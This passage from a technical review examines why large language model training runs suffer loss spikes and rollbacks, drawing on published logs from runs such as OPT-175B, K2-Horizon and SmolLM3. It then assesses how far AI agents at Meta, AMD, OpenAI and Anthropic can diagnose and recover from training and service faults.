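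This is good evidence that rounding can cause a spike, because when the researchers changed the rounding, the failures changed too. It is less clear how often this happens in normal training. The peak learning rate in this test was 0.1, while K2-V2's team used about 0.002 for a pilot model with 257 million weights. Chen and colleagues also used small batches and no weight decay (a common way to keep weights from growing), and both choices make time-bomb spikes come sooner. They concede that the results may not carry over to larger models under ordinary conditions.

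Their tests on somewhat larger models show that the problem can appear late in training. Two models with 404 million weights had nearly identical loss curves for most of a 96-billion-token run. Then the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to rise and kept rising.

Rounding errors inside attention can also destabilize training. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the arithmetic in attention's backward pass much coarser. They used a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion weights, 1 billion of which were active for each token. The loss began rising after about 19,000 steps at the coarsest setting and after 36,000 at a slightly finer one. Real rounding errors are much smaller than the ones they introduced.

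A production run also provides some evidence. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on another mixture-of-experts model, traces most of its loss spikes to low precision and to unusually large activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers. Calculating token positions in bfloat16 led to noticeably more spikes early in training. The router, which chooses the experts for each token, was also sensitive to rounding, which could make two close scores equal and send the token to a different expert. Rounding also distorted the counts used to spread work evenly, since bfloat16 can't represent every whole number above 256.

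### The role of the training data

An early finding from PaLM, a large language model from Google, suggests that a batch sets off a loss spike only when the model is already in a vulnerable state. Chen and colleagues recount that the PaLM team replayed the batches from a spike, starting from a different checkpoint, and the loss did not spike again. Tian and Paquette's repeated run also suggests that the batch alone is not the cause, since the same data in the same order produced spikes at different steps.

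Chen and colleagues tried to remove the triggers in models prone to brief spikes. Ignoring the highest-loss tokens, as few as 0.2% of the total, removed the visible spikes, but the models learned less well. Skipping the batches that had set off a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state delayed the next spike by only a few steps.

*BioMatrix* attributes its spikes to occasional batches with large gradients, which it says are more likely because its data mixes text, sequences and structures. This is plausible, but the report describes no test of it, and such batches could equally have triggered a weakness elsewhere. The overall distribution of the data may also matter. In Tian and Paquette's model, spikes require very uneven data, and language is uneven because a few words are extremely common and most are rare.

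If most batches only trigger spikes and are not the underlying cause, finding the exact text that triggered one would save little time, because the run would probably spike again on another batch.

### What prevents spikes, and at what cost

A remedy that slows every step lengthens the run even if the loss would never have spiked. On a 60-day run, a 1% slowdown adds more than 14 hours, about the time needed to retrain 2,600 steps at 20 seconds each. Most common remedies slow training by less than that, though some have other drawbacks.

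| Remedy | How it works | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Makes every step smaller | Slower learning, so more steps |
| Gradient clipping | Scales down gradients above a set size | Acts only once gradients are large |
| Normalising queries and keys | Fixes their scale before the model computes attention scores | A little extra work in every layer |
| Capping attention scores | Shrinks the query and key weights when scores get too high | Needs the largest score, which fast attention code does not output |
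| Penalty on the output layer (z-loss) | Raises the loss as logits drift from zero | Little extra work |
| 32-bit output layer | Reduces rounding error | Slow, and doubles the memory for logits |
| Lower decay rate in Adam | Lets the average of squared gradients react sooner | A noisier average |
| A simpler optimizer for the output layer | Avoids the drift that Adam causes | Needs separate tuning |

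Lowering the learning rate is the oldest remedy for loss spikes and the one most likely to add days to a run. *KiteNorm* (2026) reports that in a model with 1.3 billion weights and a standard arrangement of normalisation layers, which keep activations at a steady scale, the loss spiked at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, and training failed completely at 0.005. With KiteNorm's own normalisation, the loss did not spike at any of the learning rates tested. A more stable design can therefore save time by avoiding rollbacks and by allowing a higher learning rate.

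A very low learning rate can stop a model from learning. Near the end of K2-V2's training, the weights' overall size stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 0.0000015. The team suspected that the updates had become too small for the number format, and kept the learning rate at that level instead of lowering it to zero.

K2-V2's team also tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay together. These three settings determine how much of the run the optimizer effectively averages its updates over, and a poor choice had made spikes more frequent in small models. The main run still had spikes, most of them in the first 40% of training.

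Gradient clipping takes almost no time, and nearly every large run uses it, but it doesn't stop spikes. Chen and colleagues and the K2-Horizon team both clipped gradients at the same standard threshold and still had spikes. This may be because, according to Bai and colleagues, the dangerous phase begins while gradients are too small to clip.

Capping attention scores is hard because it requires knowing the largest score, and modern attention code is fast partly because it never stores the full table of scores. To find the largest one, engineers have to change that code or calculate the scores again, and Huang and colleagues consider both unacceptable in a large run. Moonshot AI nevertheless used a cap when training Kimi K2. Normalising queries and keys avoids the problem because it doesn't require the largest score.

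The penalty on the output layer, introduced with PaLM, adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + c\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

where $z_j$ are the logits and $c$ is typically 0.0001. Shifting every logit by 300 leaves the model's predictions unchanged but raises $\log Z$ by 300. The penalty for that is about 9, several times the usual loss of a language model, so training quickly pushes the logits back. Chen and colleagues cite tests by the open-source Marin project in which removing this penalty made the results substantially worse.

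They compared the penalty with two alternatives in their 404-million-weight models. One subtracts the average drift from the output layer after each step, and the other trains that layer using gradient descent with momentum, without Adam's separate scaling for each weight. All three methods made training more stable and greatly slowed the growth of the logits. At the highest learning rate, every version that used Adam for the output layer failed. Only gradient descent with momentum, which also needs less memory than Adam, remained stable. In the smaller models, all three methods kept the rounding error low, which suggests that they work for the same reason.

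Some models use normalisation layers without adjustable scaling factors. When Chen and colleagues added these factors to a model with 162 million weights, brief spikes became much rarer in all five pairs of runs. The change adds almost no computation, but models that had it could still develop time-bomb spikes.

Some changes to Adam can prevent spikes without making the model worse. Tian and Paquette derived a schedule that varies the decay rate during training, which avoided spikes and improved the model in their tests. Bai and colleagues suppressed a spike in a small network by raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.00000001 to 0.1 when the spike began. But a constant that large outweighs $\sqrt{v_t}$, which removes much of the adjustment that people use Adam for.

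Some remedies can be applied during a run. After obvious loss spikes, the InfiX-V1 team began to limit the activations in certain layers. The loss rose briefly, then dropped below that of the run without the limit. Such a fix saves far more calendar time than one that requires restarting from scratch.

### Recent large runs

Huang and colleagues note that Moonshot AI reported no loss spikes while training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025. The run's optimizer, MuonClip, combines the cap on attention scores with Muon, a newer alternative to Adam. This result is the strongest evidence that very large runs can avoid spikes. But there was no matching run without the cap, so it is unclear how much the cap contributed to the stability, compared with Muon, the data or the model's design.

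Spikes have continued since then. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes notable instability in models with up to 1.6 trillion weights. The team dealt with it by using short automatic rollbacks, after which it temporarily changed how the model assigned tokens to experts, and by limiting activations. InfiX-V1 and K2-Horizon, both from November 2026, also had spikes.

These three are all mixture-of-experts models or include one, but Kimi K2 is one too, so the design doesn't make spikes inevitable. Teams also count spikes differently. A team that looks only for jumps large enough to disrupt training may report none where K2-V2's detector would flag dozens of brief ones.

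### Early warning

A warning before a spike could give a team time to lower the learning rate or save a clean checkpoint. Several methods of predicting spikes have worked in experiments, but none has yet given useful warning of naturally occurring spikes in a full-scale run.

The most precise signal comes from Bai and colleagues, who measure the curvature in the direction of the gradient instead of the largest curvature in any direction. In a small network, the largest curvature passed the limit at step 179, but the loss did not spike until step 184, when the curvature along the gradient passed it too. In the model with 10 million weights, a smoothed version of this signal matched all seven spikes. However, the smoothing uses the measurement from the following step, so the signal can confirm that a spike is starting but gives little or no warning. Measuring curvature also currently takes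 too much computation to be used on large models.

Simpler rules use only the history of the loss, which every team already records. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) tested two such rules on small models learning modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). The researchers set the thresholds on one group of runs, limiting false alarms, and then applied them to new runs. One rule gave advance warning of nearly every spike, and the other, based on how rough the loss curve was, warned of all of them. Modular addition is a far more regular task than predicting trillions of tokens of text, so these results may not carry over to large language models.

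Huang and colleagues, experimenting with coarse rounding in attention, obtained the longest warning in a model of realistic design by examining how the weights had changed over the previous 500 steps. Ordinary errors point in random directions, so after $n$ steps they add up to only about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one. A biased rounding error pushes the weights in the same few directions every time, so its total grows in proportion to $n$. After 10,000 steps, the random errors have grown about a hundredfold and the biased error ten-thousandfold, so the recent changes become concentrated in a few directions.

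With the coarsest rounding, this concentration was clear by step 15,000, about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. One measure of how widely the changes were spread had fallen to 51% of its normal value, while the same measure for the weights was still at 96%. The loss was still falling, and the model's test scores were still improving. At 20 seconds a step, a team would have about 22 hours of warning.

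Two obstacles make this hard to use in practice. The researchers recognised the change by comparing the damaged run with a healthy one, which a laboratory training its largest model does not have. They also knew which fault to look for because they had introduced it. The mildest fault they tested changed the signal too, but they report no rise in the loss for that run, so it is hard to tell whether an alarm would have been an early warning or a false one.

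For mixture-of-experts models, Huang and colleagues also tracked how evenly the router spread its probabilities over the experts for each token. High learning rates and small batches made the router concentrate on fewer experts. This signal hardly responded to the fault in attention, while the attention signal responded much less to changes in the router's settings. Such signals could help engineers work out which part of a model has a problem, even if the signals don't predict exactly when the loss will spike.

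The test closest to full scale, on K2-Horizon's largest model with 375 billion weights, gave the least encouraging result on whether gradient size predicts spikes. After an unusually large gradient, the odds of a spike within the next ten steps nearly doubled, but the researchers found no measurable effect 11 to 100 steps ahead. Even this ten-step warning may have been the start of the spike itself, and at 20 seconds a step it would leave just over three minutes to respond.

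Predicting which settings are likely to cause spikes may be easier than predicting when a spike will happen. Tian and Paquette's simulation used a single checkpoint of their 1.3-billion-weight model to distinguish settings that produced spikes from those that didn't, but it did not get the timing right. The measurements it needed took about two hours on 32 chips, and simulating a layer then took five seconds on an ordinary processor. A team could run such a check on a pilot model before the main run, when it can still change the settings without discarding weeks of training.

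## What public logs record: runs rewound and runs begun again

The main run can go wrong even when a team has tested its settings on a pilot model, and the team then has to decide how far back to go. A few teams have published enough records to show how often they went back and how much training they discarded. Most of them counted restarts or steps rather than days, so we have to calculate the days lost.

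### Meta's OPT-175B

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a language model with 175 billion weights on 992 A100 GPUs in the winter of 2021–22. Meta also released the 114-page logbook written by the engineers who kept the run going.

Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The team estimated that there had also been at least 70 automatic restarts, because it had taken more than 100 machines out of the job, far more than 35 manual restarts would explain.

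That makes about 105 restarts, or one per 14,300 GPU-hours if the run lasted 63 days. Llama 3's run two years later had one unexpected interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours. The difference in manual work is larger. OPT-175B needed a manual restart every 43 hours, while Llama 3 needed significant manual intervention about once every 18 days on 16 times as many GPUs.

The loss also diverged, meaning that it rose and did not recover. The engineers usually lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, but first they had to find one that was still healthy. OPT-175B kept its weights in a 16-bit format in which very small gradients round to zero. To prevent this, the program multiplied the loss by a scaling factor before computing the gradients, and reduced the factor whenever the gradients became too large for the format. When the loss diverged, this factor tended to collapse to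 zero while the activations in the last layer surged. The engineers therefore looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink.

They also tried several other changes during the run:

- Early in training, they clipped gradients at 0.3 instead of 1.0, which helped.
- Resetting the scaling factor rescued the run from some divergences but not all.
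- They replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back.
- A newer version of the training library made the activations easier to control and also made the run faster.

These were experiments on the main run itself, so the ones that failed delayed the model.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the total delay. Meta's closing notes put the total computation at 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and Zhang and colleagues report a speed of up to 147 trillion operations a second per GPU. At that speed,

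$$\text{training time} = \frac{4.3 \times 10^{23}}{992 \times 147 \times 10^{12} \times 86{,}400} \approx 34 \text{ days}$$

The run began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022, which is 63 days counting both dates, though Zhang has also given a figure of 56 days. At full speed, the training would have taken about 34 days, or 54% to 61% of the calendar time, which leaves 22 to 29 days unaccounted for.

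Interruptions may not explain the whole gap. The 147 trillion figure was the highest speed reached. At an average of 120 trillion, the same computation would have taken 42 days, leaving a gap of 14 to 21 days. That time may include diagnostic tests, waits for replacement machines, failed experiments and discarded training.

The gap probably includes discarded training, because the total seems to cover only one pass through the planned schedule. Training takes about eight operations per weight for each token if the program recomputes intermediate results to save memory. For 175 billion weights and the 300 billion tokens of the learning-rate schedule, that comes to 4.2 × 10²³ operations, nearly the whole total.

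Even a gap of 14 days averages more than three hours for each of OPT-175B's 105 restarts. Llama 3's run lost less than 17 minutes per interruption. The OPT-175B record is therefore good evidence of how much time a run loses when people do much of the recovery by hand, but a well-equipped laboratory probably loses less today.

### K2-Horizon's forty rollbacks

*K2-Horizon* has the most detailed recent record, and its team released logs from 58 training runs. Pre-training of its largest model, with 375 billion weights, took 450,000 steps in two phases, the second with a new mixture of data. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually responded to a loss spike by resuming from the latest checkpoint. In 40 cases it went back to an earlier one, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens.

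| Model | Steps | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion weights | 600,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion, mixture of experts | 1,100,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, phase one | 210,000 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
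| 375 billion, phase two | 240,000 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

The largest model was the least stable, but size alone doesn't explain the differences in stability. The model with 7 billion weights had more than three times as many rollbacks as the one with 32 billion, although both trained on the same batches in the same order. The smaller model's longest rollback discarded 2% of its whole run.

The time lost to the rollbacks depends on how long each step took. At 20 seconds a step, the pace Meta reports for about 100,000 GPUs, the largest model's 450,000 steps would take 104 days, and the longest rollback would discard 23 hours of training.

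These counts put the total for all 40 rollbacks between about 17,500 and 164,000 steps, or 4 to 38 extra days at the same pace, since each rollback discarded more than 250 steps and none discarded more than the deepest in its phase. *K2-Horizon* describes three of the rollbacks in detail, which discarded roughly 500, 2,500 and 3,500 steps. If these were typical, the total would be about 20 days, but teams tend to describe their more dramatic cases. The released logs include clock times, so a more exact figure is possible.

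Many of the spikes left no trace in the finished model because they occurred on branches that the team later discarded. These branches contained 184 of the 267 spike episodes in phase one (69%) and 38 of the 109 in phase two (35%). The final loss curve therefore shows only 154 of the 376 episodes.

The 69% is somewhat inflated because a spike counts again each time the run replays the same steps. The run replayed one stretch of phase one, described below, dozens of times. If 45 of the discarded episodes came from that stretch, the share without them would still be 63%.

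The size of the gradient gave almost no warning of these spikes, so the team had to react after the loss had risen. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checked the last 35 minutes of losses and triggered a rollback if it found ten consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2.

These limits no longer suited the loss once the data changed. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase one, rose to 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase two, and was still 0.98 at the end of that phase. With the old limits, a normal loss would have met the first condition almost always, leaving only the second to screen out harmless spikes.

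The training account for the earlier model described in *K2-V2* shows when spikes occurred but doesn't count rollbacks, so the comparison is imperfect. Most of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with only 43% to 67% of those in the K2-Horizon runs that kept the learning rate at its peak throughout. The K2-Horizon team suspects that the constant learning rate explains the difference, since K2-V2's rate fell steadily. The smallest K2-Horizon model supports this explanation, because its learning rate also fell and 91% of its spikes came early. A team that keeps the rate high may so have to watch for spikes until the end of the run.

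After pre-training, the largest model trained for 57,000 more steps on selected data and longer texts, mostly at a lower learning rate. This stage had only three rollbacks, which together discarded between 2,100 and 3,100 steps. It also had 30 ordinary restarts, which discarded about 3,750 steps if they came at random points between checkpoints. Ordinary restarts therefore probably wasted more training in this stage than loss spikes did.

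### More than forty resumes from one checkpoint

One episode near the end of phase one shows how a run can stall even though its recovery system is working as designed:

1. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500.
2. The loss spiked again at almost the same place. The run resumed ten times, and six of those attempts got as far as step 199,538. Five of the six spiked there or within the next four steps.
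3. The team went back to step 196,000. This time the run passed the trouble spot, and so did four later resumes at step 199,500.
4. New spikes appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near step 200,520.
5. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times without getting past the next stretch.
6. A rollback to step 200,000 finally got it through.

The team deliberately set no limit on how often the monitor could return to the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures at one step would alert an engineer, who would decide how far to go back.

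A count of discarded steps greatly understates the delay in such a case. Forty replays of about 20 steps add up to 800 steps, or four and a half hours at 20 seconds each. Every attempt also needs a restart, and at ten minutes each, these bring the total to about 11 hours. If an average of 15 minutes also passed between each spike and the monitor's next check, the total rises to 21 hours. The 11-hour estimate may be closer, because in one documented attempt the run stopped only three steps after the loss had jumped.

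A simple rule for the monitor, such as trying an older checkpoint after three failures, might have avoided most of this. At the second obstacle, the checkpoint that worked was only two earlier than the one the system kept using, so the monitor would have reached it within a few hours. At the first obstacle, the team went back about 3,500 steps, and it is unclear whether a shorter rollback would have worked.

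### SmolLM3's discarded trillion tokens

Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't help if the run was flawed from the first step. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes one such run of SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights. The team abandoned the run after training on a trillion tokens and started over.

SmolLM3's loss curve had looked fine, but the team became suspicious because the model scored lower than expected on test tasks. It was also doing no better than partly trained versions of SmolLM2, its smaller predecessor, whose test results the team had kept. SmolLM3 seemed likely to end up about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost.

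The cause was a bug in the code that split each layer across GPUs. Each GPU should have drawn its own random starting weights, but *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that all the GPUs sharing a layer used the same random seed. SmolLM3's layers were split across two GPUs, so the second half of a layer began as a copy of the first. Hugging Face says half the weights were not properly initialised.

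The fresh start discarded about two days of training. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that training on 11.2 trillion tokens took 24 days on 384 H100 GPUs, which works out to 2.1 days per trillion. The 24 days almost certainly exclude the first attempt, because the final run alone would take 24 to 25 days at the speed the team expected, about 13,500 to 14,000 tokens a second per GPU. Any time the GPUs sat idle while the team looked for the bug would add to the two days.

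The delay was only two days because the run was short. If a team found a similar flaw the same fraction of the way through a 90-day run, starting again would discard eight days of training. SmolLM3's team would have lost only about five hours if it had found the bug after 100 billion tokens, although test scores are less informative that early. Directly comparing the starting weights on the two GPUs could have exposed the bug before the first training step.

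*Plumbline* (2026), a study of faults in training software, suggests that checking each part of the training process against a trusted reference could prevent many fresh starts. It catalogues 61 problems, 32 of them silent, and such checks were the first to find 29 of those 32. In one example, code that split a model across eight GPUs added up a gradient twice, so some weights received eight times the correct gradient.

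*Plumbline* also describes faults that appear only when a run resumes. A program loads the weights, optimizer state and other parts of a checkpoint separately, and one part can be restored incorrectly without an error message. In GLM-5.3-Flash, the optimizer lost its step count when its state was stored in CPU memory. A run that restarts dozens of times has many chances to pick up such a fault. Training would continue normally, and the team might blame a later problem on the data or the learning rate.

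Most problems don't require restarting training from the beginning. Hugging Face recommends repairing loss spikes during the run, and the BLOOM team repaired its run after the model's copies had silently drifted apart. The run's other documented stops were short. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that a deadlock in the data-loading program and a shortage of disk space stopped the run for 5 to 10 hours at a time.

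The BLOOM team also chose to lengthen the run. During training, new research suggested that models of that size should be trained on more data, so the team added 25 billion tokens to the planned 341 billion. This took about a week at the run's average pace. Comparing the planned and actual finishing dates would count that week as a delay, even though no failure caused it.

### Slow starts on new chips

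New hardware can delay a model even without crashes. The South Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion weights, on 480 of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs soon after their release. According to *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the company had three months for pre-training and chose a model size that fit that schedule.

At first, the software made poor use of the new chips. Each GPU processed 4,000 tokens a second, only a quarter more than an older H200. After a series of fixes, the speed reached 7,200. The planned 19.7 trillion tokens would have taken 119 days at the original speed, a month longer than the schedule allowed, but took only 66 days of computing at the higher speed. The fixes therefore saved up to 53 days, though the report doesn't include the time spent on them.

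Some of the problems were specific to the B200. Triton, a widely used compiler for GPU code, did not yet support the latest version of CUDA, so the engineers patched it by hand. They also had to change the attention code before the model would compile. Gradients became unstable when one operation handled too many tokens at once. Limiting the number of tokens fixed this and made training 6% faster. A team could easily have mistaken that instability for the effect of a bad learning rate.

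Other problems had little to do with the new chips:

- Speed per GPU fell by 22% when the team went from 16 machines to 60, because every machine had to exchange gradients with all the others. Dividing them into six groups of ten, with most of the traffic inside each group, recovered nearly all of the loss.
- One part of the model converted numbers to a 32-bit format for accuracy and never converted them back, so later calculations ran more slowly than necessary. Converting them back made training 14% faster.
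- The storage overload that made the job take more than eight hours to start arose partly because every worker loaded the complete dataset before selecting its own part.

The slow start-up was probably worse for the schedule than it sounds, because the team could make only two or three attempts a day while still looking for other faults.

Interruptions took little time compared with these software problems. *From Detection to Recovery* covers the same cluster, and its counts of failures and discarded training come from this project. A 60-machine session was running for 96.6% of the 73 days on record, so the cluster was without one for about two and a half days. Discarded training took another 23 hours during the 55 days with detailed measurements. The actual loss was higher, because sessions also spent time loading data or failing to start, but still far below 53 days.

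*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with the next chip, the B300. Early test versions of PyTorch 2.10 did not fully support it, while later ones ran more slowly on both the B200 and the B300. The team found a daily release that worked well by repeatedly testing the middle one of those remaining, a method that takes about six tests for 60 releases. For the run itself, the team set an alarm to go off if no step finished within three minutes.

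Several of Solar Open's fixes are now part of PyTorch, so later B200 users don't need to repeat that work. Teams that adopt a chip early do most of this work. The largest laboratories have more engineers and closer contact with the chipmaker, so their delays may be shorter than Upstage's would have been.

### Which runs leave a public record

Only a small and unusual group of teams publishes logs. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), part of an open handbook on training, lists six sets of public logs for language and image-language models, the most recent from 2023. They come from Meta, Hugging Face, Bloomberg, a group at Tsinghua University and BigScience, the research collaboration that built BLOOM. The list dates from February 2024, so it can't show whether fewer teams published logs afterwards, but K2-Horizon shows that some still do. The laboratories with the most capable models have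 published nothing comparable about their recent runs.

Five of the six logs describe models that their developers finished and presented to the public. The sixth is BigScience's chronicle of its 2021 experiments with a 108-billion-parameter model, before BLOOM. A company that gives up on a model after two months has little reason to publish a report, so the worst delays are the least likely to appear in public logs. Averages from these logs therefore probably understate how often large runs fail completely.

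Some delays in the published runs may also be longer than they would be at a larger laboratory. BLOOM, SmolLM3, Solar Open and OPT-175B each used fewer than 1,000 GPUs, and some of their teams had few people available at night or on weekends. A laboratory that runs a cluster of 100,000 GPUs can afford engineers on call at all hours and a large stock of spare machines, but it also has far more hardware that can fail. Public logs can't show which effect is larger.

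Even a team that is open about its work may disclose a delay only months later, and the run can seem smooth to outsiders in the meantime. When Hugging Face released SmolLM3 in July 2025, its announcement gave the training time as 24 days and did not mention the discarded trillion tokens. The *Playbook* described the restart from scratch almost four months later.

Training logs don't record the time when no job is running. The *K2-Horizon* timeline of all six models leaves out the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran small experiments or waited for machines. These gaps may have been longer than all the rollbacks combined. They also delayed the finished model, unless the team could do that work while an earlier stage was still training.

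## How far AI agents can take over diagnosis and recovery

Ordinary software already handles most interruptions, including all but three of the 466 in the Llama 3 run. An AI agent (a language model that can run commands, search logs and read code on its own) would mainly help with the few cases this software cannot handle, some of which take hours or days to resolve.

An agent could remove most of the wait for a person to respond and shorten detection and diagnosis, but it can do much less to speed up repairs, reloading and retraining.

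| Part of the lost time | What an agent can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | Shorten it, mostly for slow machines and silent errors | Simple checks already catch clear faults within seconds |
| Waiting for a person | Remove most of it | Approval of risky changes |
| Diagnosing | Shorten it, sometimes from hours to minutes | Hardware tests, and waiting for an intermittent fault to recur |
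| Replacing or repairing hardware | Choose which machine to drop | The repair itself, if no spare is free |
| Reloading | Nothing during the stop | All of it, unless someone has improved the start-up code beforehand |
| Retraining discarded steps | Choose a better checkpoint | Every step since that checkpoint |

How much time an agent saves depends on how well a team already recovers from failures. If each of Llama 3's three manual interventions stopped the run for eight hours, an agent that cut each stop to one hour would have shortened the 54-day run by 21 hours. Up to four and a half days of other losses would have remained. Saving three hours on each of OPT-175B's 35 or more manual restarts would have shortened its training by more than four days.

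An agent could also avoid some pointless retries, such as K2-Horizon's forty-odd resumes from one checkpoint, although a simple rule could have prevented those too.

### Meta's agent for communication timeouts

A communication timeout usually means that one process has fallen out of step with the others, and the error message seldom points to the cause. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues described how an AI agent at Meta investigates these timeouts:

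1. The agent lines up the records from all the processes and groups the processes by the last collective operation each one reached.
2. It works backwards to the earliest point where the groups differ. This may be well before the operation in the error message.
3. It finds the source code that was running at that point and looks for a condition that can differ between processes. For example, one process may skip the rest of a step because of something in its own share of the data.
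4. It proposes two or three small checks at that point, such as a test that every process has made the same decision.

An engineer then confirms the diagnosis and writes the fix. In the example, the fix would make the processes share one decision, so that either all of them leave the step early or none do.

The third step is the agent's main contribution because people have had to do it by hand. Few engineers at Meta know how to do it well, and an agent can read unfamiliar code much faster than an engineer can.

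The proposed checks save time only when a fault happens again, and the team still has to wait for that. The check then stops the job at once and reports which condition was broken, instead of letting the job hang for ten minutes and end with a vague message.

Liu and colleagues write that the approach has worked well for them with a little guidance from people. They give no success rate, number of incidents or estimate of time saved, and their worked example is a generic scenario. Manual diagnosis takes hours to weeks, so the approach could save a lot of time, but there is no public figure for how much it has saved Meta.

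They also suggest two ways to prevent these timeouts. An agent could watch the order of collective operations during training and flag code that might let processes diverge. Or a central controller could decide the order for every process, as in PyTorch's Monarch system. The controller would prevent many of the timeouts without AI, leaving the agent fewer to debug.

### AMD's diagnosis agent

The chipmaker AMD has published more detailed cases. In *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale*, Huang and Gu (2026) gave commercial coding agents a set of written procedures, of the kind an experienced engineer would follow, and a single database of measurements from the GPUs, network, machines and training program. The database survives if the job crashes.

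In one case, a job on 24 machines slowed from 3,293 tokens a second per GPU to 2,520 without any error message. The agent found network problems on four of the machines. A person resubmitted the job without those machines, and the speed returned to 3,287. A run left at the lower speed would lose more than five and a half hours of progress every day.

In another, the coordinating software stopped a job after reporting that two processes had crashed. The agent noticed that one of them had finished a training step and then logged the notice of its own crash. Measurements showed that the GPUs on both machines had drawn about 900 watts throughout the 15 minutes when the processes were supposedly dead, as did those on a healthy machine. The processes had been working normally, and the fault was in the software that carried their regular "still alive" signals. Without this evidence, a team might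 have replaced two good machines and then had the job stop again for the same reason.

A third job ran 1% slower after loading a checkpoint than an identical job that started from scratch. The only clear difference was about 17 extra active threads on each machine. The agent traced them to connections that the loading code had opened and never closed. Two patches recovered most of the lost speed. On a 60-day run, the slowdown would have added about 15 hours, and few engineers would have spent days looking for the cause.

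The agent can also find that the hardware is not at fault. When a mixture-of-experts model began to slow around step 450, all the hardware measurements were normal. The model had changed how it distributed tokens among its experts, which increased communication between machines. Replacing hardware would have delayed the run without fixing the slowdown.

(The fifth case was a routine performance profile.)

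Huang and Gu report that each request led to a useful result within minutes, but the agent would probably be slower with a new kind of fault. Several of the cases were hard to explain at first and needed repeated analysis and correction, and the team added to its written procedures after some of them. The agent may be quick partly because people had already worked out what to look for. All five cases are successes, so they can't provide a failure rate, and none involved a job with more than 192 GPUs.

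Huang and Gu also warn that the agent may reach no conclusion if important measurements are missing, and that simultaneous faults can mislead it. They advise people to verify its recommendations before taking any action with serious consequences.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

By early 2026, OpenAI researchers had used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for GPT‑5.3‑Codex, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). Codex tracked patterns during training and proposed fixes, and early versions of the new model helped debug its own training. OpenAI did not say how much downtime this avoided.

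OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that between January and August, the company's researchers notably increased their use of agents for some tasks, including monitoring runs and giving technical help. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments had fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them.

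These changes suggest that researchers now spend less time waiting for a colleague, which is the delay an agent can most easily remove. But the number of questions measures delay only indirectly, and most of the questions probably concerned ordinary experiments rather than the company's largest runs.

Agents also still need human help. Over six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If an agent gets stuck at 3 a.m. and nobody responds until 8 a.m., the run may lose five hours.

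OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, saying that other models had played a significant role in supervising its training, Axios reported. This was a first for the company's models. Supervising could mean watching the run for faults or grading the model's answers, so the statement is weak evidence about debugging.

Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, is more sceptical. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about using Claude during outages of Claude's own service, Palcuie says that Claude does not fix the company's incidents, and that Anthropic might not need to hire so many people for the job if Claude could.

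Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at collecting evidence. One New Year's Eve, Claude investigated a burst of server errors and found that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, part of a group of roughly 4,000 created in the same way. Claude concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported a software bug and looked no further.

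Claude is much worse at telling causes from effects. The service that runs Claude caches partly processed prompts to avoid repeating the work. When the cache fails, the extra processing looks like a surge in requests. Claude repeatedly blamed the surge on demand and recommended more servers, even after Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note fixed this mistake but not similar ones elsewhere.

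The same kind of mistake is easy to make in training. In the ByteDance job, for example, irregular memory clearing looked like a network fault, and an agent that blamed the network would have sent engineers to inspect healthy cables.

### Service outages and training faults

Meta has published figures for a different agent, which investigates incidents in its online services. Mitra (2026) reports in *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* that the median time from detecting an incident to bringing it under control fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8. The agent has investigated more than 1,000 incidents, and its first hypothesis about the cause is correct about 40% of the time.

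Its leading hypothesis also matches that of a senior engineer about 80% of the time. If both figures cover the same incidents, the engineers' first guesses can be right at most 60% of the time, which would be the 40% where both are right plus the 20% where they disagree. So the agent may not be far behind the experts at guessing the cause, and the hard part for both is checking the guess. The median time fell over a year in which other things at Meta probably changed too, so the agent may not account for all of the drop.

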